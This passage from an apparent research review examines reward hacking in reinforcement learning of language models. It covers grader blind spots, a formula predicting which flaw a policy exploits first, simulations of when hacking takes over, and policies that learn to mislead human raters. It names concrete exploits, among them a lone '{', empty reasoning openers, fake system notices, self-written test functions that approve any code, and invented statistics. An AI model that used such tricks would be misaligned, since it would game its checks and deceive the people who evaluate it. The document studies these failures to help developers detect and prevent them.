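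A rubric can also have blind spots that testing the grader will not reveal. After a policy was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the panel used the rubric to compare it with the original policy, and preferred the trained one on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

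About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore gain points by adding material, with little penalty for mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this explanation rests on correlations, and they did not train on rebalanced rubrics to confirm it.

### The gap between two judges as a warning

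Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is too expensive to use at every step, but a developer can use a better judge occasionally. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per word, as the gold judge every 20 steps. Both judges graded the same answers to questions from benchmarks not used in training.

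On the medical benchmark, the gold score and GPT-4o-mini's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues look for evidence of reward hacking in the moment when one judge's score falls while the other's rises. They do not treat the size of the gap as evidence, because one judge may simply be more generous than the other. If GPT-4o-mini always gave 29 points more, the gap would be large from the beginning, but the two scores would still rise and fall together.

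A judge's bias need not be constant, though. If the gold judge penalized long answers, its scores would fall as the policy's answers grew longer, even if they were no worse. In these experiments, every answer from the ordinary policy hit the length limit late in training on science questions. Yang and colleagues accept that their test cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also read the answers. They found repeated headings and empty lists that satisfied general criteria without adding much content.

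To slow the exploitation, they removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time. All answers to a prompt in the same step are graded on the same criteria, so comparisons among them stay fair.

Removing about half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The peak scores hardly changed. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so removing criteria reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In the medical experiment, removing 60% of the criteria did more harm than good.

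The method doesn't need a list of blind spots, so it is attractive when an audit has probably missed some. But the evidence for it comes mostly from single runs. That evidence also overlaps with Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence on reward hacking, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge and took rubrics from the same collection.

Developers may be able to tell when to stop training without a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The difference between the two likelihoods shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In each of their four main runs, a measure based on this difference closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak grader's own reward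 kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop.

### Why other studies find that errors do little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) seems to contradict these results. They trained the language model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results used as rewards. In their main experiment, they reversed every result for a whole group of answers with probability *p*.

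For *p* up to 20%, the trained policy's average score was within one percentage point of the score with correct rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% or more it dropped substantially. These estimates are rough; the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The earlier formula for random error explains much of this tolerance. The false-positive and false-negative rates both equal *p* here, so the errors multiply the average advantage by 1 − 2*p*. At *p* = 20%, training still pushes in the right direction on average, at 60% of its original strength. At *p* = 50%, the average push is zero.

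Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular kind of wrong answer earned points reliably. The result therefore does not cover blind spots, and they say explicitly that their experiments do not model persistent ones. The pattern of random errors also mattered. When they corrupted 10% of individual answers or test results instead of whole groups, the final score was 2 to 3 points lower than with correct rewards, although they had only two runs of each kind.

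The study also replaced the tests with language models that guessed whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached when a computer ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

Separating random from systematic error therefore removes most of the conflict, as Gupta and Joshi argue. This distinction fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which random errors mostly delayed learning, while some systematic false positives stopped or reversed it.

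Those experiments also show that a verifier with a lower error rate can be worse to train against. Egashira and colleagues made one verifier accept wrong sums that were close enough to the right answer in either direction, and another accept only those on one side. The second accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training against it gave worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the policy to err in that direction.

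Random errors can still lower performance substantially. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Some systematic errors, meanwhile, are not exploitable. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring false positives. MBPP, a public collection of programming problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs always pass them. Zhang trained small models on 250 of these problems, rewarding one group using the original tests and another using about 105 tests per problem.

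The original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new problems, the main model did only 0.2 points worse than when it trained with the larger test set, and Zhang's 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. About half of the false positives in these runs were programs with real bugs. The rest also failed the larger set, but that did not prove they were wrong.

These errors were persistent but did not spread, and the share of undeserved rewards stayed flat or fell over 400 steps. Each weak test accepted particular wrong programs for one problem, and the untrained models already wrote such programs. The policy had no general trick, such as outputting a single symbol, that would work on every problem.

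An audit before training also predicted well which problems would give undeserved rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Across problems, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved rewards given during training. Used as a forecast of harm, however, the count would have overestimated the damage. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

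The choice of policy and test can also make a bad grader look acceptable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so findings that training tolerates errors may not hold for other models.

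### Gold judges are models too

Huang, Mahmoud, Yang and their colleagues all used language models as the gold reviewer. In the mathematics study, GPT-4o agreed closely with people, but this was tested on ordinary answers, not on answers a policy had learned to write to please a grader. That limitation matters little when the answer is a lone "{", which is obviously not a solution, but it matters more when the reviewer has to judge whether a medical answer meets a criterion.

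Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with expert graders about as well as experts agree with one another, but its three members may make the same mistakes. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. Credit given by the training grader counts as exploitation only if all three members reject it. This rule prevents one unusually strict judge from inflating the exploitation rate, but it also excludes any mistake the training grader shares with a panel member. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid some of this uncertainty by planting known biases in the training judge.

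A policy can also learn to fool the gold judge without training against it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge as well. This made the reasoning judges seem harder to exploit than judges that did not reason. The policy's answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

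The experiments by Egashira, Plesner, Zhang and their colleagues avoid this problem because a program supplied the gold verdict. But the experiments mainly cover sums and short Python programs, and Zhang's results show that even a program's verdict depends on which tests the program runs.

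## Predicting which flaw training will exploit, and how long the prediction lasts

A grader's test scores alone can't show whether training will exploit one of its flaws, because the policy has to write a flawed answer before the grader can reward it. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested whether measuring both the grader and the policy beforehand is enough to predict which flaw the policy will exploit first.

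### Measuring exposure

For each kind of bad answer, or pattern, they multiply three numbers:

exposure = answers per training step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Multiplying the number of answers per step by how often the policy writes a pattern and how often the judge accepts it gives the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training. Suppose each step has 256 answers. A pattern the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 63% of the time earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 rewards per step. A pattern the policy writes 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7, although an auditor who looked only at false-positive rates would worry about it more.

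Lyu and colleagues measured the false-positive rate by submitting one fixed text per pattern as the answer to each of 471 mathematics problems. They used exact texts because a policy learns to write particular strings, and a judge may treat similar strings very differently. Acceptance rates for some strings differed from the average for their type by up to 67 percentage points.

The propensity estimates come from 4,000 answers sampled from the starting policy. By the 3/*n* rule, a pattern that never appears in that sample probably has a propensity below 0.075%. Its exposure is then at most 0.19, even if the judge always accepts it.

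Most kinds of worthless answer are rarer than that. Before training, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote 174,760 answers, and only 19 matched any of the study's 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would give only one undeserved reward every 36 steps on average.

Measuring such low rates by ordinary sampling takes many samples. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has tried importance sampling, which draws answers from a source that produces exploits more often and then corrects for the difference. If the source is 1,000 times as likely as the policy to write a certain exploit, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the policy on exploits and had the original policy continue from the copy's reasoning. Early in training, the resulting estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude, so an exposure based on them could make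 a dangerous pattern look negligible.

### Setting up the test

Lyu and colleagues instead raised the propensities on purpose. They replaced some of 2,000 correct answers from the policy with worthless ones, then fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Huang and colleagues had tested 13 of the 14 patterns of worthless answer, and the other was a reasoning opener such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it.

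They divided the patterns into three groups and gave each group a different dose, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated the doses across three starting policies so that each pattern received every dose once. The same pattern could therefore be common in one run and rare in another, while the judge, and so the false-positive rate, stayed the same.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each graded one run for each combination of starting policy (three) and problem difficulty (easy or hard), for a total of 24 runs. Three more judges, held back to test whether the findings carried over, graded nine runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls with no planted patterns. Before training, the policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times.

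During training, the policy answered a separate set of problems every ten steps. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that had the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

### Which flaws the policies exploited

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it had neither. The 12 runs shared three starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be.

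False-positive rates alone were good at separating patterns that the policy exploited at some point from those it never did. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and a higher exposure 97.4% of the time. Exposure helped more in predicting which pattern the policy would exploit first. The judges' ordinary accuracy predicted worse than chance.

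Lyu and colleagues tested the product directly in six further runs. In each run they planted only two patterns, together in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure pointed to one pattern while propensity or the false-positive rate pointed to the other. They recorded their predictions before training. They ran each pair of patterns twice, and the table shows the first run for each pair.

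| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirmed the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| A | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | A lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| C | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
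| C | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

Exposure also gave a rough idea of when. In the main runs, a policy had usually collected a few hundred undeserved rewards for a pattern before the exploit took hold. The fitted rule is approximately

first exploit at step 280 / exposure,

with a 90% range from about half that step to nearly double it. The pattern that earned 6.5 rewards per step in the earlier example would take over at around step 40. The one that earned 0.7 would need about 400 steps, longer than the whole run. All six runs in the second experiment fell within the predicted range, but the exploits came early, after 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps.

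In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92, but this number is not a safe limit elsewhere. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for one chosen word. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of answers at the start, or 0.4 answers per step, and spread to half of answers within 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 48% by step 100.

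Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times as high as Lyu and colleagues did, which may explain why such low exposures were enough. The starting rates are also uncertain, because they are all consistent with a sample of 640 answers, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once.

### The two verifiers from the earlier study

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the original model. Lyu and colleagues also reran this comparison. They trained the same three starting policies against both verifiers, so any difference had to come from the verifiers or from chance.

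On hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier, but only one exploited the original. Exposure accounts for this difference. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The original verifier's highest exposure exceeded 1.92 for only one starting policy, the one that later exploited it.

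Huang and colleagues' attack had missed most of this difference because it averaged over several single symbols. The policy needed only one that worked.

The rerun did not reproduce the original discovery, though. When Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with no planted patterns against the fine-tuned verifier, it wrote only five worthless answers of these types in 76,800 attempts and exploited none of them. Huang and colleagues' policy had found the "{" without planted patterns, but only after about 450 steps.

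### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. It appeared in seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both the hard and the easy problems, so they were no easier to fool on the hard ones.

The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, giving each accepted answer 1 point and the others 0. The mean is *q* and the sample standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7), so the advantage of an accepted answer is

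(1 − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

Early in training, the judges that the policies could fool accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. Each successful exploit pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

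Rejected exploits push the policy the other way. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability *f*, the pattern's average advantage is

(*f* − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7).

Training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts the pattern 63% of the time (*f* = 63%), its average advantage is about +1.0 on hard problems and slightly below zero on easy ones. Training therefore doesn't push a policy that can already solve most problems toward the pattern.

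Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity. The score separated exploited patterns from the rest slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it ranked patterns on easy problems lower. An auditor can calculate the score from the same samples by also having the judge grade the policy's ordinary answers. But the easy and hard problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap.

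Prime Intellect found that a model can also learn to exploit a flaw sooner when the task is too easy. In another experiment, its model had to write short texts that met a list of constraints and received a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the ordinary reward required meeting every constraint, which was nearly impossible, "silver" appeared in half of all answers within 38 steps. When only the easiest constraint counted, this took 47 steps. It took longest, 77 steps, when the model could earn partial credit on seven constraints and still had room to improve.

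The two findings are compatible because the exploits work differently. A lone "{" replaces the solution, so it can never earn more than a correct answer. The word "silver" can be added to a good answer and increases its reward. If all eight answers in a group earn full marks for the task and one also contains "silver", their rewards differ only by the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about 2.5, however small the bonus. Easy prompts may therefore offer little protection against flattery, padding and other flaws that a policy can add to good work.

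### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs with pairs A and B, the other pattern took over 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first one by the end of training. Its starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5.

The formula for the average advantage shows how this can happen. At first the judge in pair B accepts about 21% of answers, so both patterns become more common, and the policy learns "{" first because it writes that pattern more often. Once nearly all the answers in each group use "{", *q* is about 69%, the same as the judge's acceptance rate for "{", and the average advantage of "{" falls to zero. The judge accepts "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so that pattern still has an average advantage of about +0.3.

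A second pattern can take over only if the policy keeps writing it. In the remaining run, the claim about unnamed theorems had a higher false-positive rate than the first exploit but had disappeared from the policy's answers, so it never took over. In all six runs where Lyu and colleagues saw a second exploit, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first, so a rare pattern that the judge almost always accepts should stay on the repair list even if its exposure is low.

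The policy can also exploit another flaw after one is repaired. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer's patch might. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first one in the original run.

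Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted none. In the fourth, the pattern with the highest exposure was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the notice offered almost no advantage and did not spread. The policy instead exploited the pattern that ranked third by exposure. Average advantage weighted by propensity would not have predicted that pattern either.

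These results come from one small policy, trained without a KL penalty for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues knew all 14 patterns in advance and had written a detector for each. Planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, and nobody has yet shown that exposure predicts flaws that a policy discovers without them.

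The choice of model may also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected. Fine-tuning experiments suggested a reason. After learning to hack some problems, GPT-OSS models readily hacked others, while Qwen 3 models tended not to.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

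A developer who cannot remove every flaw may want to know how long a planned run can last before hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) describes a simulator that estimates this. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's answers exploit a flaw.

They trained models on programming problems with known loopholes. In one version, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will check the solution but does not show the function. The model can write its own run_tests() that approves any solution.

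SimHack does not simulate the language model itself. It tracks how likely the policy is to produce each of three outcomes on every problem: a correct program, a hack or something else. These probabilities are the policy's behavior state. A simulated run works as follows:

1. Sample answers from the real starting policy to estimate the three probabilities for each problem.
2. Choose the next problems according to the training plan, and draw the outcomes of their answers at random from the current probabilities.
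3. Compare the rewards within each group of answers, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for all problems, including those not chosen, since learning to hack one problem can make the policy more likely to hack others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the planned run ends.

SimHack learns the size of the updates in step 4 from real training runs. Repeating the whole simulation 100 times gives a range of possible onsets.

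Deng and colleagues collected 325 real runs, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they instead estimated the onset from the median of five real runs of each plan, the error was 23.5%, measured against five other runs of the same plan.

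A simulation can be more accurate than real runs because onsets vary so much between repetitions that five runs are too few to pin down the median. The average error also makes the predictions look slightly more accurate than they are. Both methods had zero error on one plan, presumably because hacking never reached half of the answers before those runs ended. Over the other seven plans, SimHack's average error was about 13%.

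The experiments also showed that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine the onset. One policy hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach the 50% mark. Even with the same starting policy, the onset shifted when Deng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per problem.

This is consistent with the results on exposure. Lyu and colleagues compared flaws within a single run, where the problems and learning rate were the same for every flaw, while Deng and colleagues compared runs in which those conditions differed. Exposure can rank the flaws within a run correctly even when the timing rule fitted to one set of runs is wrong for another.

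Hacking began sooner with more answers per problem, as we would expect from the exposure formula. It also began sooner when training started with the easiest problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when fewer correct answers compete with the hacks.

The researchers used SimHack to choose four orderings of the same problems that it predicted would delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Before hacking began, policies trained on the chosen orderings were also slightly better at writing correct programs, by 4.7% in relative terms.

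SimHack can also estimate which problems spread hacking to other problems, and these are not always the ones that fail most often. In a second environment, the prompt showed example tests, and a program could pass by memorizing their answers. Before training, genuine but faulty solutions were much more common than memorized answers, yet memorization eventually dominated. One of the problems SimHack ranked as most influential had produced a program that hardcoded the example answers and returned zero for every other input.

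The ten small runs used to fit SimHack took about 133 GPU hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Simulation therefore saves computing time when a developer compares more than about three plans. But the small runs must contain hacking that a detector can recognize, so SimHack can't give a warning about a flaw nobody has seen.

### Biases that accompany good answers

Both studies mainly examined answers that are plainly worthless. A rubric judge may also slightly favor a feature that can appear in both good and bad answers. CHERRL, released in June 2026 by Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University (not the group that discovered the triple-spacing bias), tests how soon a policy finds such a preference.

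CHERRL uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric and a second one to look for a chosen feature. The training reward is

biased score = rubric score + 0.5 × *b*,

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The policy sees only the biased score, while the researchers can follow both parts separately. They tested four biases, toward certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a particular three-part format. A policy with 4 billion parameters trained on general instructions or medical questions, with one bias at a time.

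They counted hacking as starting at the step where the biased score had moved away from the rubric score and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for these two conditions and used the starting step that came up most often.

| Bias | Task | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | Medical questions | 1.02 | Step 68 |
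| Certain words | Medical questions | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Certain words | General instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Three-part format | General instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical questions | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | General instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The policy never learned to exploit friendly closings on general instructions or the special format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's answers to those prompts.

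The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and bad answers. If 10% of good answers and 18% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.22, and the ratio is about 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

Hacking came later for biases with lower odds ratios, with only one of the six out of order. Training reinforces good answers even without the bonus, along with any feature that tends to appear in them. If a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus first has to outweigh their lower rubric scores. Exposure doesn't capture this because it counts rewarded answers without accounting for what else raised or lowered their scores.

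Six runs are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. Wang and colleagues also calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps of training, so they did not make a true forecast. An auditor could calculate the same ratio from the starting policy's answers, if the feature appears often enough in them.

When trained on medical questions, the policy took longest to find the self-praise bias, but that bias did the most harm. Training without an added bias raised the policy's score on a medical test from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1. It ended at 43.2 with friendly closings and 44.4 with the favored words. Self-praise also did the most damage in training on general instructions. A map that ranks flaws only by how soon a policy will find them could therefore rank the most harmful one last.

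Biases also spread at different speeds once the policy had found them. In most runs, the feature's share of answers rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting policy to use this format, it did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. An auditor could run this test before training to see which flaws a policy could exploit easily once it found them.

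### When the reward model changes too

Developers who train against a learned reward model often retrain it in rounds, using people's preferences on the current policy's answers. Each round should therefore remove some of the flaws that the policy has been exploiting.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) followed this process through four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. In each round it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and much smaller reward models learned from those comparisons. The policy had 410 million parameters.

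In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero when the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. These diminishing returns fit what Gao and colleagues had calculated earlier, that the benefit of collecting fresh labels *k* times grows only with log *k*.

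Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of the gold scores. In each round, the two distributions first became more alike as the policy approached answers like those used for retraining, then diverged again as further training moved the policy beyond them. Retraining therefore made the reward model reliable over a wider range of answers, but the policy could still leave that range.

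Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Part of the benefit came from having more data, since this method had four times as many comparisons by the last round. But using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, so fresh answers helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

Starting each round from the original policy worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it did not recover from the overoptimization in earlier rounds, even with a better reward model. Similarly, when Egashira and colleagues introduced a perfect checker partway through training, the policy kept using its trigger word.

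Repeated rounds are not guaranteed to produce a stable reward model, meaning one that retraining would leave unchanged. A known theorem guarantees this if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a different kind of answer score highest.

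Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can even make its flaws worse. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary training ignores this influence. The policy can keep producing answers that exploit a flaw, and the feedback on them can reinforce the reward model's errors. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences.

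Gauthier and colleagues calculate how a policy that looked ahead would behave. In a simplified case, it would adjust the reward for each answer by

−(*r* − *U*) × *g*,

where *r* is the current score, *U* is the answer's true value and *g* measures how strongly retraining on the answer would change its score. An overrated answer therefore loses points, especially if retraining would soon correct its score anyway.

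*U* is unknown in practice, so the method estimates the adjustment from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. A drop in an answer's score suggests that the reward model had been overrating it. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, an LLM judge called 46% of the comparisons ties and preferred the adjusted policy's answers to those from ordinary training in 55% of the rest. With access to the true preferences, the adjusted policy won 63%.

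The two studies retrained their reward models differently, which may explain why one found steady improvement and the other found a risk of collapse. Wolf and colleagues trained a fresh reward model each round and got the best results by keeping all the old data and resetting the policy. Gauthier and colleagues' neural-network simulation kept updating the same small reward model on only the 50 most recent answers. In both studies the new labels were correct by definition, so neither shows whether retraining would remove a blind spot that human raters share.

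### How often to redraw the map

The two parts of exposure go out of date at different rates. A false-positive rate for a fixed text should hold as long as the judge and its instructions stay the same, but even a modest upgrade to the judge may change it. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B never accepted it. A developer who replaces the judge, changes its prompt or retrains the reward model should measure the false-positive rates again before continuing training.

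Propensity changes with every update to the policy, but tracking it requires no extra sampling. At 256 answers per step, 16 steps of training produce 4,096 answers, slightly more than Lyu and colleagues sampled for their original estimate. A program that recognizes the known patterns could count them in those answers and recalculate exposure.

Under their training settings, the first exploit could come as early as step 150/E, where E is the highest exposure. If E is 3, that is step 50, which leaves time for about three such counts. The 150 depends on the learning rate and other settings, so a developer would have to estimate it again from a few small runs. The developer would also need a new ranking right after any patch, because the policy can soon move to another flaw.

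Counting known patterns will not reveal new ones, so someone also has to read recent answers or repeat the search for biases on them. Part of this can be automated. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads training logs without seeing the separate rubric score and compares early answers with late ones to find a pattern that has become more common. Across their six runs with hacking, it misestimated the onset by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

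When developers retrain the reward model in rounds, they need a new map for each round, because the model's errors and the policy's answers may have changed. Old flaws should stay on the list, since a reward model trained only on recent answers can lose what it learned from earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues stopped after four rounds, so we don't know how many it would take before a new map showed nothing to fix.

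## Human raters and deployed systems

Most of the training experiments so far used a model or a program as the grader. People may behave differently, because a persuasive answer can change the mind of a person judging it. Journal reviewers missed most of the errors planted in papers, but nobody had optimized those papers to get past the reviewers. An auditor also needs to know how often people misjudge answers from a model trained to win their approval.

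### People judging a trained policy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. Problems had 34 tests on average.

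The training rewards were designed to imitate human judgment. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a more general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

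New raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. The readers could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people 15 minutes to read.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
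|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' answers were hardly more correct after training. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the increase. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after training, so the increase did not come from just a few gullible raters. Even before training, raters were wrong far more often than the small fraction ε allowed in Irving's debate proposal.

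Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward they were more consistent, and some included invented statistics that raters found convincing. The trained policy's faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on those tests.

The false-positive rate could have risen without any change in the raters. Suppose people accept 30% of wrong answers when the argument is clumsy and 75% when it is polished. If training raises the share of wrong answers with polished arguments from 24% to 78%, the false-positive rate rises from 41% to 65%. "Wrong answers" is therefore too broad a category for a blind-spot map. An auditor who had measured clumsy and polished arguments separately could have anticipated the increase, but would have needed to know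 that polish mattered.

### Problems with the 2024 experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code for the reading task. The training program cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the policy, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage at all. The policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so training could reward little besides persuasiveness.

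Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer base model and had the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased, the opposite of the original result.

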